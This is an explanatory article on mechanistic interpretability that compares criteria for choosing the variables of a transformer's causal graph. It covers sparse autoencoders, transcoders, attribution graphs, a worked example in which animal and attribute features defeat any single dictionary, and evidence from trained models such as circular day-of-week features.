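# Choosing the variables of a neural network's causal graph: circuit sparsity and its rival criteria

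## Background: turning a network into a graph of causes

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a neural network's internal computations produce its outputs. Researchers often describe these computations as a causal graph. Each node, or variable, is a quantity inside the network that the graph treats as one unit. Each edge is a direct influence of one node on another, with a weight for its strength and sign. A circuit is the part of the graph that carries out one behavior, such as choosing between "is" and "are" after a noun.

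A researcher has to choose the graph's nodes before computing its edges, and the network's design does not settle which nodes to choose. *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (Olah, 2022) compares this problem to reverse engineering a compiled computer program. A running program's memory is a long string of bytes, and an engineer has to work out which bytes belong together as one variable before they can understand an instruction that adds two variables. In a neural network, the activations (the numbers each layer produces for a given input) correspond to the memory, and the learned weights correspond to the instructions. A weight describes how one activation affects a later one, so a researcher has to understand both activations before they can understand the weight.

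### The residual stream, attention heads and neurons

Most of the networks at issue are transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector of several hundred to tens of thousands of numbers. Each layer then updates that vector twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write the two updates for layer $l$ and token $t$ as

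$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}\left(x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,t)};\, x_{\text{pre}}^{(l,1:t)}\right)$$

$$x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1,t)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\left(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l,t)}\right)$$

The first line adds the outputs of the attention heads, which move information between tokens. Each head assigns a proportion to the current token and each earlier one (the attention pattern), applies a linear map to their vectors, and adds up the results in those proportions. The second line adds the output of a multilayer perceptron, or MLP, a block of neurons that processes one token at a time. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the token's vector and passes it through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The neuron then multiplies its own fixed output vector by the resulting number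 and adds the product to the MLP's output.

Both updates only add to the vector, so at any depth it is the sum of the original token embedding and the outputs of all the earlier layers. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this sum the residual stream and treat it as a communication channel. Each layer "reads" from the stream through a linear projection and "writes" to it by adding the result of a second one. Because both operations are linear, multiplying the output weights of an early layer by the input weights of a much later one gives a "virtual weight" that connects the two directly, and edges between distant layers depend on these virtual weights.

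### Why the coordinates of the stream are arbitrary

The individual coordinates of the residual stream might seem the natural nodes, but a short piece of algebra counts against them. Let the stream hold the row vector $h$, and let the next layer read it through the matrix $W$, so that the layer receives $hW$. Now take any rotation $Q$, a matrix for which $QQ^{\top} = I$, and replace $h$ with $hQ$ and $W$ with $Q^{\top}W$. The next layer receives

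$$(hQ)(Q^{\top}W) = h(QQ^{\top})W = hW,$$

which is exactly what it received before. If one makes the matching change in every matrix that touches the stream, the whole network computes the same function with entirely different coordinates.

Rotating the axes used to describe a stream can change the number of edges in the graph. Suppose a stream with two coordinates holds $(3, 1)$ and a neuron reads it with the weights $(2, 0)$. The neuron receives 6, all from the first coordinate. If we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, the same stream becomes $(2\sqrt{2}, -\sqrt{2})$ and the weights become $(\sqrt{2}, -\sqrt{2})$. The neuron still receives $4 + 2 = 6$, but now both coordinates contribute. A graph that uses the old coordinates as nodes therefore has one edge into the neuron, while a graph that uses the new ones has two, although both describe the same computation exactly.

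Transformers also rescale the stream before each layer reads it, and *Teacher Supervision over Representation Equivalence Classes* (2026) identifies this normalization as the only obstacle to the argument. The paper confirms the algebra numerically to about $10^{-14}$. RMSNorm, a common form of normalization, removes the obstacle because it divides a vector by the root mean square of its entries, which a rotation leaves unchanged. *ARO* (2026) uses this fact to state the symmetry exactly for a whole transformer.

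Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, tried the rotation on a trained model with 200 million parameters and a version of RMSNorm. They multiplied every matrix that touches the stream by a random rotation or its transpose. The test loss was about 3.02 nats before the rotation and barely changed. Training from a different random seed changed it much more.

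Training does, however, make some coordinates behave differently from others. In the same study, a typical layer of the unrotated model had between 20 and 60 coordinates, out of 1,280, that took extreme values somewhere in a test batch. The researchers suspect that the training algorithm, Adam, is the cause because it normalizes its updates one coordinate at a time, but they aren't certain. When they trained models with a random rotation between the stream and the layers, the extreme values vanished from the stream and the models performed just as well. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) notes that earlier work had described these special axes only as anomalies, without any functional role. So although the axes are real, they are a poor guide to the network's variables.

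An MLP's nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so rotating the neurons' activations would change the output. Olah expects this to encourage features to line up with single neurons. A graph made of neurons also involves no approximation. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things.

### Superposition and learned dictionaries

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storing of more features than there are dimensions. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) studied it in small ReLU networks trained on synthetic data. When each feature is active only rarely, such a network can store more features than it has dimensions, but this causes some interference, which the nonlinear functions have to filter out. The residual stream of a large model is clearly under pressure to store features this way. In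 a 50-layer transformer, the layers before layer 25 typically contain 100 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions.

If features outnumber dimensions, no rotation can give each one its own coordinate. This is why researchers turn to a dictionary: a set of directions, often many more than there are dimensions, whose weighted sum should rebuild an activation vector. The most common way of learning one is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network trained to rebuild activations from a few active directions. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, give a pair of equations for it:

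$$z = f(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder $W_{\text{enc}}$ turns the activation vector $h$, which has $d$ entries, into a much longer vector $z$, often at least 32 times as long. The function $f$ keeps the entries of $z$ nonnegative. The decoder $W_{\text{dec}}$ then sums its columns, the dictionary directions, weighted by the entries of $z$. Training typically minimizes $\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. The first term penalizes reconstruction error, the second pushes most entries of $z$ to zero, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the trade-off between them.

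A transcoder has the same two equations but a different target. It takes in what an MLP takes in and tries to produce what the MLP puts out, so its loss is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda\|z\|_1$. One can then remove the MLP and run the transcoder in its place. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features take their input at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

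$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\left(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}x^{\ell}\right), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'=1}^{\ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}a^{\ell'}$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the approximation of that layer's MLP output, and JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. Their largest CLT for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active per token. Their CLT for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial Anthropic model, had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active per token.

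| Choice of nodes | What it takes in | What it rebuilds | What becomes a node |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP neurons | – | Nothing; the neurons are part of the network | The activation of one neuron |
| SAE | Activations at one place | The same activations | One entry of $z$ at that place |
| Transcoder | The input of one MLP | The output of the same MLP | One entry of $z$, in place of the MLP's neurons |
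| Cross-layer transcoder | The stream at one layer | Part of the MLP outputs at that layer and later ones | One entry of $a^{\ell}$, with an output vector for each layer it writes to |

A separate line of work takes its nodes from rank-one pieces of the weight matrices, called parameter subcomponents, instead of from activations.

Papers on dictionaries call each entry of $z$ a "feature", which can be misleading. Strictly, a feature of the model is a variable that the network's own computation reads or writes. An analyst trains the dictionary to reconstruct activations, so an entry of $z$ may or may not be a feature in this sense.

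### Building the graph

For example, Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave the open language model Qwen-3 14B a prompt that ends with "Someone who handles financial records is" and investigated why it continues with "an" instead of "a". Their graph contains transcoder features for "accountant", a word the model has not yet produced. These feed into features that promote "an".

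Building such a graph starts with the nodes. In a transcoder graph they are the active features at each token position, together with the token embeddings at the input and the logits at the output. (A logit is the score that the model gives to a possible next token.)

The next step is to measure influence. The most direct method is ablation, which replaces the value of a node with zero, a mean or another fixed value, or patching, which replaces it with the value from a different input. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, define the effect of a node $a$ on an output measure $m$ as

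$$\text{IE}(a) = m\left(x_{\text{clean}} \mid \text{do}(a = a_{\text{patch}})\right) - m(x_{\text{clean}})$$

For instance, $x_{\text{clean}}$ could be "The teacher", $x_{\text{patch}}$ could be "The teachers", and $m$ could be the log probability of "are" minus that of "is". A node with a large effect matters to the choice of verb. But this takes a separate run of the network for every node, which is too slow when there are very many of them. A first-order approximation is much cheaper:

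$$\text{IE}(a) \approx \nabla_a m \cdot (a_{\text{patch}} - a_{\text{clean}})$$

Two forward runs and one backward run give this estimate for all nodes. If the replacement value is zero, the estimate is the negative of the gradient times the activation. Marks and colleagues found the estimate accurate for most nodes but too low in the first MLP and the early residual stream. Summing gradients at ten points between the original and replacement values gave better results there, and they used this version in their experiments.

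What the formulas above measure is the total effect of a node on the output, along every path. An edge needs the direct effect of one node on another, and here SAEs run into trouble. Between an SAE feature before an MLP and one after it lie a great many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so the gradient from one feature to the other changes with the input. Transcoder features replace those neurons, which leaves only linear steps in between, provided that the researcher also freezes the attention patterns and the normalization factors at the values they take on the input. The edge from a source feature $s$ to a target feature $t$ is then

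$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of the source and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the linear paths from its output vectors to the target's encoder vector. The edges into a feature sum exactly to its input before the threshold.

A graph built with attention frozen does not explain why the model attends to a particular word. For the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", the graph of Ameisen and colleagues contains an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the prediction "Sally", but it leaves out how the model came to attend to that earlier word, which is most of the computation in this example.

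Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the third step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute values of the edges, scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1, and collect them in a matrix $A$. The strength of all paths between any two nodes is then

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$$

They keep the nodes that account for roughly 80 percent of the influence on the output, then the edges that account for about 98 percent of what remains. This typically removes nine nodes in ten. They acknowledge that the threshold is arbitrary, and the size of the graph depends heavily on it. A completeness score measures how much of the input to the important nodes the graph accounts for. For one prompt about an acronym, a strict threshold left 27 nodes with a score of 0.58, while a looser one left 236 nodes with a score of 0.87. A node count therefore means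 little without a measure of how much the nodes explain.

Faithfulness is one such measure, and computing it is the last step. The researcher ablates everything outside the circuit $C$ and checks how much of the behavior survives. Marks and colleagues set the outside nodes to their average values and compute

$$\frac{m(C) - m(\emptyset)}{m(M) - m(\emptyset)},$$

where $M$ is the full model and $\emptyset$ is the model with every node ablated. If the full model scores 4, the fully ablated model 1 and the circuit 3.4, faithfulness is 0.8. They also run the test in reverse and ablate the circuit alone, in which case the score should fall to 0.

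One can also test single paths. When Hanna and Ameisen set the "accountant" features to zero, the probability of "an" fell on the prompts where "an" was the right answer. The effect was much weaker when they changed those features but held all the others fixed, so most of the influence seems to run through the intermediate features, which is consistent with the graph. Such checks are important for transcoder graphs because a transcoder can match an MLP's outputs while using a different mechanism. In a toy model whose mechanism was known, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found cross-layer transcoders that replaced a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step shortcuts, and the usual sparsity penalties can encourage this.

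### Error nodes

No learned dictionary rebuilds activations perfectly. Marks and colleagues handle this by writing the activation as

$$x = \hat{x} + \epsilon(x)$$

and treating the remainder $\epsilon(x)$ as a node in its own right, the error node. In their SAEs for Pythia-70M, a small open model, the remainder accounted for 1 to 15 percent of the variance. That may sound negligible, but removing the errors in the residual stream severely disrupted the model.

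Transcoder graphs use the same device. In *Replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, the interpretability company Goodfire distinguishes two ways of putting a CLT into a model. A full replacement model uses the CLT's approximation of every MLP output. With the largest CLT for the 18-layer model, the full replacement model agreed with the original on the most likely next token in only half of the test prompts. A local replacement model also adds back the difference between each MLP output and its approximation on one prompt, so that its output on that prompt matches the original model's exactly. These differences are the error nodes of the graph.

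Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so we can't trace causes back past them. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a request for malware, written in scrambled capitals and misspellings, that Claude 3.5 Haiku refuses. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so nobody can trace where the refusal came from. Each error node is also a whole vector counted as a single node, so a graph can look small because a few error nodes carry a large part of the computation.

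### Per-input graphs and global graphs

The graphs so far show the connections that are active on one input, whereas a global graph would show the connections that exist over all inputs. A per-input graph does not generalize by itself. For example, Dunefsky and colleagues imagine a researcher who finds, on one sentence, that a feature for Polish surnames activates some later feature. The researcher cannot tell from that sentence whether English surnames would also activate the later feature, or whether some Polish surnames would not.

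With transcoders, an edge between two features at the same token splits into a part that varies with the input and a part that does not:

$$\underbrace{z^{(l,i)}(x)}_{\text{changes with the input}} \; \underbrace{\left(f_{\text{dec}}^{(l,i)} \cdot f_{\text{enc}}^{(l',i')}\right)}_{\text{fixed}}$$

The first factor is the earlier feature's activation. The second is a dot product between the direction the earlier feature writes to, $f_{\text{dec}}$, and the direction the later one reads from, $f_{\text{enc}}$. It depends only on the weights, so one can compute it without running the model. These fixed products are the obvious choice of edges for a global graph.

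Nearly every pair of features is connected by a virtual weight. Ameisen and colleagues found large virtual weights between features that never activate together on real text, and such weights have no effect on what the model does. For a feature that promotes the names of games, many of the strongest connections had no clear relation to games. The results improved when they multiplied each weight $V_{ij}$ by a measure of how often the source $i$ and the target $j$ are active together, $\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]/\mathbb{E}[a_j]$, but this correction can hide a feature that only keeps another one inactive. They had more success in a narrow domain, where most global edges among the features active on problems such as 36 + 59 made sense.

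Sparsity in one kind of graph therefore does not guarantee sparsity in the other. An inactive feature contributes no edges to a per-input graph, so having few active features on each input helps keep that graph small, but it does not do the same for the global graph.

### Four criteria for choosing nodes

The steps above will produce a graph from almost any set of nodes, so we need a separate criterion for choosing the set. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that interpretability methods support claims of different strength. Decoding a concept from a layer, or rebuilding the layer with low error, only establishes an association, whereas an ablation shows the effect of an intervention, at least on the inputs the researcher tried.

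Researchers use four criteria to choose the graph's nodes. The simplest, reconstruction loss, measures how closely a dictionary rebuilds the activations or outputs it replaces. Agreement with linear probes measures how well nodes match the directions found by a simple classifier trained on labeled examples of a concept. Causal abstraction requires that changing a node affect the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding variable affects the output of a simpler, human-readable algorithm. Circuit sparsity ranks sets of nodes by how few nodes and edges their circuits need to reach a given faithfulness.

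## An example in which no single set of variables gives sparse circuits

Researchers usually apply these criteria to choose one set of nodes for each layer, then use that set to draw every circuit that passes through the layer. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher at Goodfire, devised a thought experiment in which every feature is simple and easy to interpret, but any single set of nodes makes some of the circuits look dense.

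Suppose a language model has a feature for each of 1,000 animals. Each feature is active only when the text is about that animal, so very few are active at once. The model stores all 1,000 in a subspace with 50 dimensions, which themselves represent attributes such as size, furriness and tail length. The direction for "elephant" is a combination of these attributes. When the text mentions an elephant, one can describe the activation vector exactly either as a single animal feature with the value 1 or as 50 attributes with various values.

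Some of the model's circuits look up facts about one animal and read along that animal's direction. Others read an attribute, such as a circuit that reads furriness to connect an animal in the room with trouble for people who have allergies. An attribute circuit need not concern animals. The model may use the same size direction for houses and economies, in which case a circuit about economic growth could read it too. The animals and the attributes are both features of the model in the strict sense, because the network's own computation reads both.

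### The assumption that fails

Bushnaq uses the example to separate three assumptions that researchers often make together. Let $a(x)$ be the activation vector on input $x$, $c_i(x)$ the value of feature $i$, and $f_i$ its direction.

1. Features are scalar: a single number $c_i(x)$ gives the value of each one.
2. Features are linearly readable: $c_i(x) \approx f_i \cdot a(x)$.
3. Features sum to the activation: $a(x) = \sum_i c_i(x) f_i$, where the sum runs over all the features the model represents in that layer.

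Bushnaq thinks many people treat the third assumption as a consequence of the first two. An SAE's decoder is also built on this assumption, so anyone who treats the entries of an SAE as the model's features has already accepted it.

The example satisfies the first assumption, since the value of every animal and every attribute is a single number. It also satisfies the second. If the 50 attribute directions are perpendicular, a circuit can read each attribute exactly. The 1,000 animal directions can't all be perpendicular in 50 dimensions, but if they are roughly random, the overlap between two of them is typically about $1/\sqrt{50}$, or 0.14. When an elephant is present, a circuit that reads along "elephant" receives 1, while a circuit that reads along "parrot" receives a little interference, which a threshold can usually remove.

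The third assumption fails. The animal features alone sum to the activation, and so do the attribute features alone. If we write $c'_j$ and $f'_j$ for the values and directions of the attributes, the sum over all 1,050 features is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{1000} c_i(x) f_i + \sum_{j=1}^{50} c'_j(x) f'_j = 2a(x),$$

which is twice as large as it should be.

### A case with four animals

A version with two attributes is small enough to work through by hand. Let the first axis be size and the second furriness, with negative values for small and hairless animals. The four animals are

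- bear: $(0.8, 0.6)$
- pig: $(0.6, -0.8)$
- frog: $(-0.8, -0.6)$
- hamster: $(-0.6, 0.8)$

Each vector has length 1. The bear and the frog point in opposite directions, as do the pig and the hamster, and all other pairs are perpendicular. If the bear is present, a circuit that reads along "pig" or "hamster" receives 0, and one that reads along "frog" receives $-1$. A ReLU turns this into 0, so the frog circuit stays inactive. Trained networks sometimes use this arrangement. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small autoencoder with a ReLU to store 12 correlated features. The autoencoder placed the features in opposite pairs when it had 6 to 10 dimensions available.

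When the bear is present, the bear circuit reads along $(0.8, 0.6)$ and receives $0.64 + 0.36 = 1$, while the size circuit reads along $(1, 0)$ and receives 0.8. Any correct graph has to account for both inputs. Each node contributes its value times the dot product of its direction with the direction the circuit reads.

| Nodes | Activation written as | Input to the bear circuit | Input to the size circuit |
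|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 1 × bear | 1 | 0.8 |
| Attributes | 0.8 × size + 0.6 × furriness | 0.64 + 0.36 = 1 | 0.8 |
| Both, at half strength | 0.5 × bear + 0.4 × size + 0.3 × furriness | 0.5 + 0.32 + 0.18 = 1 | 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8 |

The bear circuit has one edge if the nodes are animals and two if they are attributes. In the full example, the circuit with attributes as nodes would have 50 edges.

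The half-strength dictionary contains every direction that any circuit reads, and it reconstructs the activation perfectly, but only by halving all the values. The bear node holds 0.5 although the bear circuit acts on 1, and the size node holds 0.4 although the size circuit acts on 0.8. To make up the difference, each circuit needs extra edges from the other kind of node. An uneven split, such as 90 percent of the activation for the animals and 10 percent for the attributes, would change the weights but remove none of the edges. Bushnaq stresses that a better encoder can't solve this, because no encoder can make the 1,050 true values add up to the activation.

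Even if a dictionary with both kinds of direction can choose among them for each input, it can describe an activation well without giving the value that the size circuit uses. A reader of Bushnaq's argument suggested the case of an unusually cute rabbit, and an unusually large bear works the same way. Let the bear's activation be $(1.0, 0.6)$. Using only the animal directions, this is $1.16 \times \text{bear} + 0.12 \times \text{pig}$, which is an awkward description. The mixture $1 \times \text{bear} + 0.2 \times \text{size}$ is easy to understand, but its size node holds only 0.2, while the size circuit receives 1.0. The remaining 0.8 still arrives through an edge from the bear node.

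### Counting the edges

In the full example with 1,000 animals and 50 attributes, suppose that 100 circuits each read one animal and 10 circuits each read one attribute. The table gives the number of edges in the global graph, excluding interference between animals.

| Nodes | Edges into the 100 animal circuits | Edges into the 10 attribute circuits | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 1,000 = 10,000 | 10,100 |
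| Attributes | 100 × 50 = 5,000 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 5,010 |
| Both, at half strength | 100 × 51 = 5,100 | 10 × 1,001 = 10,010 | 15,110 |
| Each circuit's own variable | 100 × 1 = 100 | 10 × 1 = 10 | 110 |

In the animal graph, the size circuit has 1,000 edges because every animal has some size. In the attribute graph, the elephant circuit has 50 edges because an elephant has some value of every attribute. The half-strength dictionary needs all the edges of both graphs, so it is less sparse than either. Only the last row has sparse circuits throughout, and no dictionary can produce it.

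Of the two ordinary dictionaries, the attribute dictionary needs fewer edges here, but this depends on the mix of circuits. With $A$ animal circuits and $B$ attribute circuits, the animal graph has $A + 1000B$ edges and the attribute graph has $50A + B$. The two are equal when there are about 20 animal circuits for each attribute circuit. If the model had 300 animal circuits instead of 100, the animal graph would have fewer edges, with 10,300 against 15,010. Which graph has fewer edges therefore depends on how common each kind of circuit is, and a researcher who compares the totals may wrongly conclude that the nodes of the graph with fewer edges are the model's variables.

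A researcher also can't remove the extra edges by deleting the weak ones. A unit vector in 50 dimensions has entries of about 0.14, so an edge from an animal to the size circuit typically has that weight. The overlap between two animals, which the table leaves out as interference, is typically about 0.14 too. The two kinds of edge differ only in what the receiving circuit does with them. The elephant circuit has a threshold that discards the 0.14 it receives from a parrot, while the size circuit uses the 0.14 as information about the parrot's size.

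Per-input graphs hide the problem almost completely. Suppose the only animal in a text is an elephant. In the animal graph, the elephant circuit and the 10 attribute circuits each have one active edge, for a total of 11. The total would be the same if each circuit kept its own variable, so judged on this text, the animals look like a perfect choice of nodes. By the same count, the attribute graph has 60 active edges and the half-strength dictionary has 71.

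The size circuit has an edge from "elephant" in one text's graph, from "parrot" in the next, and from some other animal in the one after that. To a researcher comparing the graphs, the model's single rule (read the size) looks like 1,000 separate facts. As with the Polish surnames that Dunefsky and colleagues imagined, the researcher can't tell from a clean graph for one input what the circuit will do on the next.

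Bushnaq proposes to find both kinds of variable by starting from the circuits, which means decomposing the weights and looking at which directions the pieces read and write. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) notes that such pieces can imply a set of directions in activation space even though the method never decomposes that space. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026), Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a later version of the method to a language model with 67 million parameters.

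### Is an elephant more than its attributes?

Several readers objected that the model in the example has no elephant feature. If the elephant direction is just a sum of attributes, they argued, then the attributes are the basic units and "elephant" is a name for a combination that often occurs. Such a model could not distinguish a tiny, furry, pink elephant without a trunk from a rabbit with the same attributes. On this view, a dictionary should learn only the attributes, for the same reason it should learn "red" and "square" instead of "red square".

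Bushnaq agrees that the model can't represent an elephant without its attributes, but doesn't think this settles which nodes to use. Some combinations of attributes have their own circuits, and a graph made only of attributes needs 50 edges to show each one. One could equally call neurons the basic units of any network, since every feature is some combination of them, but that wouldn't make a graph of neurons easier to read. I think this reply refutes the claim that attributes are enough, though it depends on the stipulation that circuits for single animals exist.

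The model can also represent an unusual elephant. To encode a tiny one, it can add the "tiny" direction to the elephant direction. An elephant's value on any one attribute is only about $1/\sqrt{50}$, so the two features interfere with each other by about 0.14. A further circuit could read the sum of the two directions and store facts about tiny elephants. A "cute rabbit" comes out slightly cuter than "cute" alone, because the rabbit adds some cuteness. Bushnaq finds this unsurprising, as human associations seem to work in a similar way. However, the model can't set all the attributes of an elephant to arbitrary values. Bushnaq estimates that a 50-dimensional space can hold at most around $\sqrt{50}$ such features at once, or about seven, whatever their geometry, so using random directions would not remove the limit.

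In a stronger version of the objection, each animal has a label direction independent of its attributes. The activation would then be a sum of elements from a dictionary of 1,000 labels and 50 attributes. Bushnaq replies with a variant in which the animals occupy 100 dimensions, 50 for attributes and 50 with random directions that act as labels, and expects much the same problem.

Whether that is right depends on what the animal circuits read. If the elephant circuit reads only the label, it has one edge, and the total falls back to 110. If it reads the whole elephant direction, and the label and the attributes make up equal parts of that direction, half of its input comes from the label and half comes through 50 edges from the attributes. Training might favor the whole direction, because a circuit that reads all of it receives 1 from an elephant and typically about 0.10 from another animal,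 whereas a circuit that reads only the label receives 0.71 and the same 0.10. These figures assume that the animals' attributes are unrelated. For a horse and a zebra, which share most of their attributes, the label would be more useful than the attributes. One of the objectors similarly suggested that a circuit might learn to read "elephant and gray" because the training data contained no pink elephants to correct it.

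Another reader brought up fine-tuning. Suppose further training adds a new attribute to the model: whether an animal's name scores well in Scrabble. An old circuit, which stores the fact that elephants are afraid of mice, still reads the old combination of attributes. A new circuit reads that combination plus the Scrabble attribute. The two circuits have no variable for elephants in common. If elephants had a separate label, both circuits would read it, and a researcher could say that both concern elephants.

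Bushnaq answers that the same thing can happen in a model with random directions. Fine-tuning may shift the elephant direction slightly to reduce interference with newly learned features, while the old circuit may keep reading the old direction. In either model, a good tool should show two circuits that read related but distinct features. This seems a fair answer, but it makes a short list of nodes harder to achieve, because "elephant" may stand for several slightly different variables in one layer.

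### Evidence from trained networks

The example is constructed, but Bushnaq guesses that such cases are common, since a language model contains very many circuits, which have no obvious reason to share one set of variables. Researchers have since found several parts of the example in trained networks, but none of the studies below shows circuits of both kinds reading the same subspace.

One part is the meaningful geometry, which Bushnaq considers central. Prieto and colleagues trained autoencoders to record which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage of Wikipedia text. When the hidden layer was small, or when training penalized large weights, words that often occur together received overlapping directions, because the overlap helps the network reconstruct them. In 81 percent of the test passages containing "Beatles", the other words improved the reconstruction of "Beatles". The statistics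 of text alone can therefore give related features related directions.

The same study gives a clear case of attribute circuits. The researchers trained a small network to judge the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, for example that Seattle is north-west of Denver. Linear probes recovered the coordinates of cities left out of their training data with an $R^2$ of 0.98. The network's accuracy fell from 98 to 93 percent when the researchers kept only the coordinate directions of the embedding space, and to 22 percent when they removed only those directions. A graph with cities as nodes would need up to 1,000 edges to show how this network reads latitude. However, the task never requires the network to recognize a particular city, so the other kind of circuit is unnecessary.

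Language models also seem to read attributes. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) built directions for 32 scales, such as soft to hard, by averaging the differences between pairs of antonyms. They projected the vectors of 360 words onto these directions in two Llama models, with 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. The projections correlated with human ratings on every scale, with coefficients from just above 0.3 to more than 0.8. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline, 2025) had earlier found similar directions in token embeddings.

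In the 2026 study, the researchers also shifted a word's vector along one scale, only at the positions where the word appeared, and then asked the model to rate the word on the other scales. The ratings changed roughly in proportion to each scale's overlap with the first, which suggests that later computation reads these directions or something close to them. The overlaps were large. Three components explained over 45 percent of the variance among the 32 directions in the smaller model and over 33 percent in the larger one, compared with about 9 percent if the directions had been perpendicular. Real attributes thus overlap more than those in the example, and a circuit that reads along one of these directions would have several edges even in a graph whose variables are attributes.

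Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for circuits that read a single entity, in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They searched for MLP neurons that respond consistently to one person or place across different prompts. In Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model, the best candidate was in the first six layers for 198 of 200 entities. Reversing and amplifying the neuron for Barack Obama reduced the model's recall of facts about Obama to 12 percent of its normal level, while recall about Donald Trump barely changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 passed this kind of test.

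The researchers also replaced the entity's name with a placeholder and switched on the entity's neuron. The right answer then appeared among the model's top five predictions for 63 percent of the questions it could answer when given the name, compared with 2 percent when they used a different entity's neuron. The causal evidence was weaker in the six other models they tried. These neurons are very early in the network, where they seem to help build the representation of an entity. The results show that a model can have components devoted to one entity, but not that later circuits look up facts by reading a direction composed of attributes.

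Both kinds of information can be present at the same token. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) summarizes earlier work which found that early MLP layers load an entity's attributes onto the last token of its name, and that an approximately linear map can recover many of them from there. The paper itself finds redundancy in the layers that do this, so a single neuron is unlikely to be the whole circuit.

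Learned dictionaries give more direct evidence on whether entity directions are combinations of attributes. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE to rebuild the 49,152 directions of a GPT-2 SAE from a smaller set of 2,304. The direction for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, fame, Germany and astronomy, among others. With about four parts per direction, the second SAE explained 55 percent of the variance in the original directions.

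The other 45 percent could be labels specific to individual entities, as in Bushnaq's 100-dimensional variant, or attributes that four parts were too few to capture. The result also describes a dictionary's directions and doesn't show which of them the model's circuits read. *MetaSAEs* (2026) treats the splitting as a defect and trains the two SAEs together, penalizing directions in the first that the second can easily reconstruct. If such a penalty replaced the animals in Bushnaq's example with attributes, the size circuit would become simple, but the elephant circuit would have 50 edges.

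## Features arranged on circles and curves

The example of animals and attributes was constructed. In trained language models, researchers have found related features that lie in order on a circle or a curve, and the number of edges also depends on the choice of nodes there. The days of the week, the best-studied example, lie on a circle. A graph could give each day its own node or treat the plane containing the circle as a single two-dimensional node.

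### Days and months in GPT-2, Mistral and Llama

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, first define when a feature requires several dimensions. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of its coordinates splits it into simpler parts that either vary independently, as latitude and longitude might across place names, or are never active together, like indicators for breeds of dog. A circle doesn't split in either way. However we rotate the axes, knowing the horizontal coordinate of a point on the circle leaves at most two possible vertical coordinates.

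The researchers used SAEs to look for such features. An SAE is likely to represent a circle with many directions that point to different places around it, because with only two directions, most points would need both at once, which the sparsity penalty discourages. Neighboring directions will then have high cosine similarity. In the simplest version of the method, they linked every pair of dictionary directions whose similarity exceeded a threshold and treated each connected group as a cluster. They then rebuilt the activations from one cluster at a time and plotted the main axes of variation.

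This method produced circles in GPT-2 for the days of the week, the months and the years of the 20th century, each in the right order. Mistral 7B, a larger open model, had circles for days and months. The first axis mostly measured how strongly the feature was active, so the full shape is more like a cone. The days ranked 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th out of 1,000 GPT-2 clusters on an automatic score for irreducibility. Engels and colleagues don't know why they found so few other clusters they could interpret.

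They next tested whether models use the circles, with prompts such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B correctly answered 31 of 49 questions about days and 125 of 144 about months, and Llama 3 8B correctly answered 29 and 143. GPT-2 correctly answered only 8 and 10 even though it has both circles, so a model can have a circle without being able to calculate with it.

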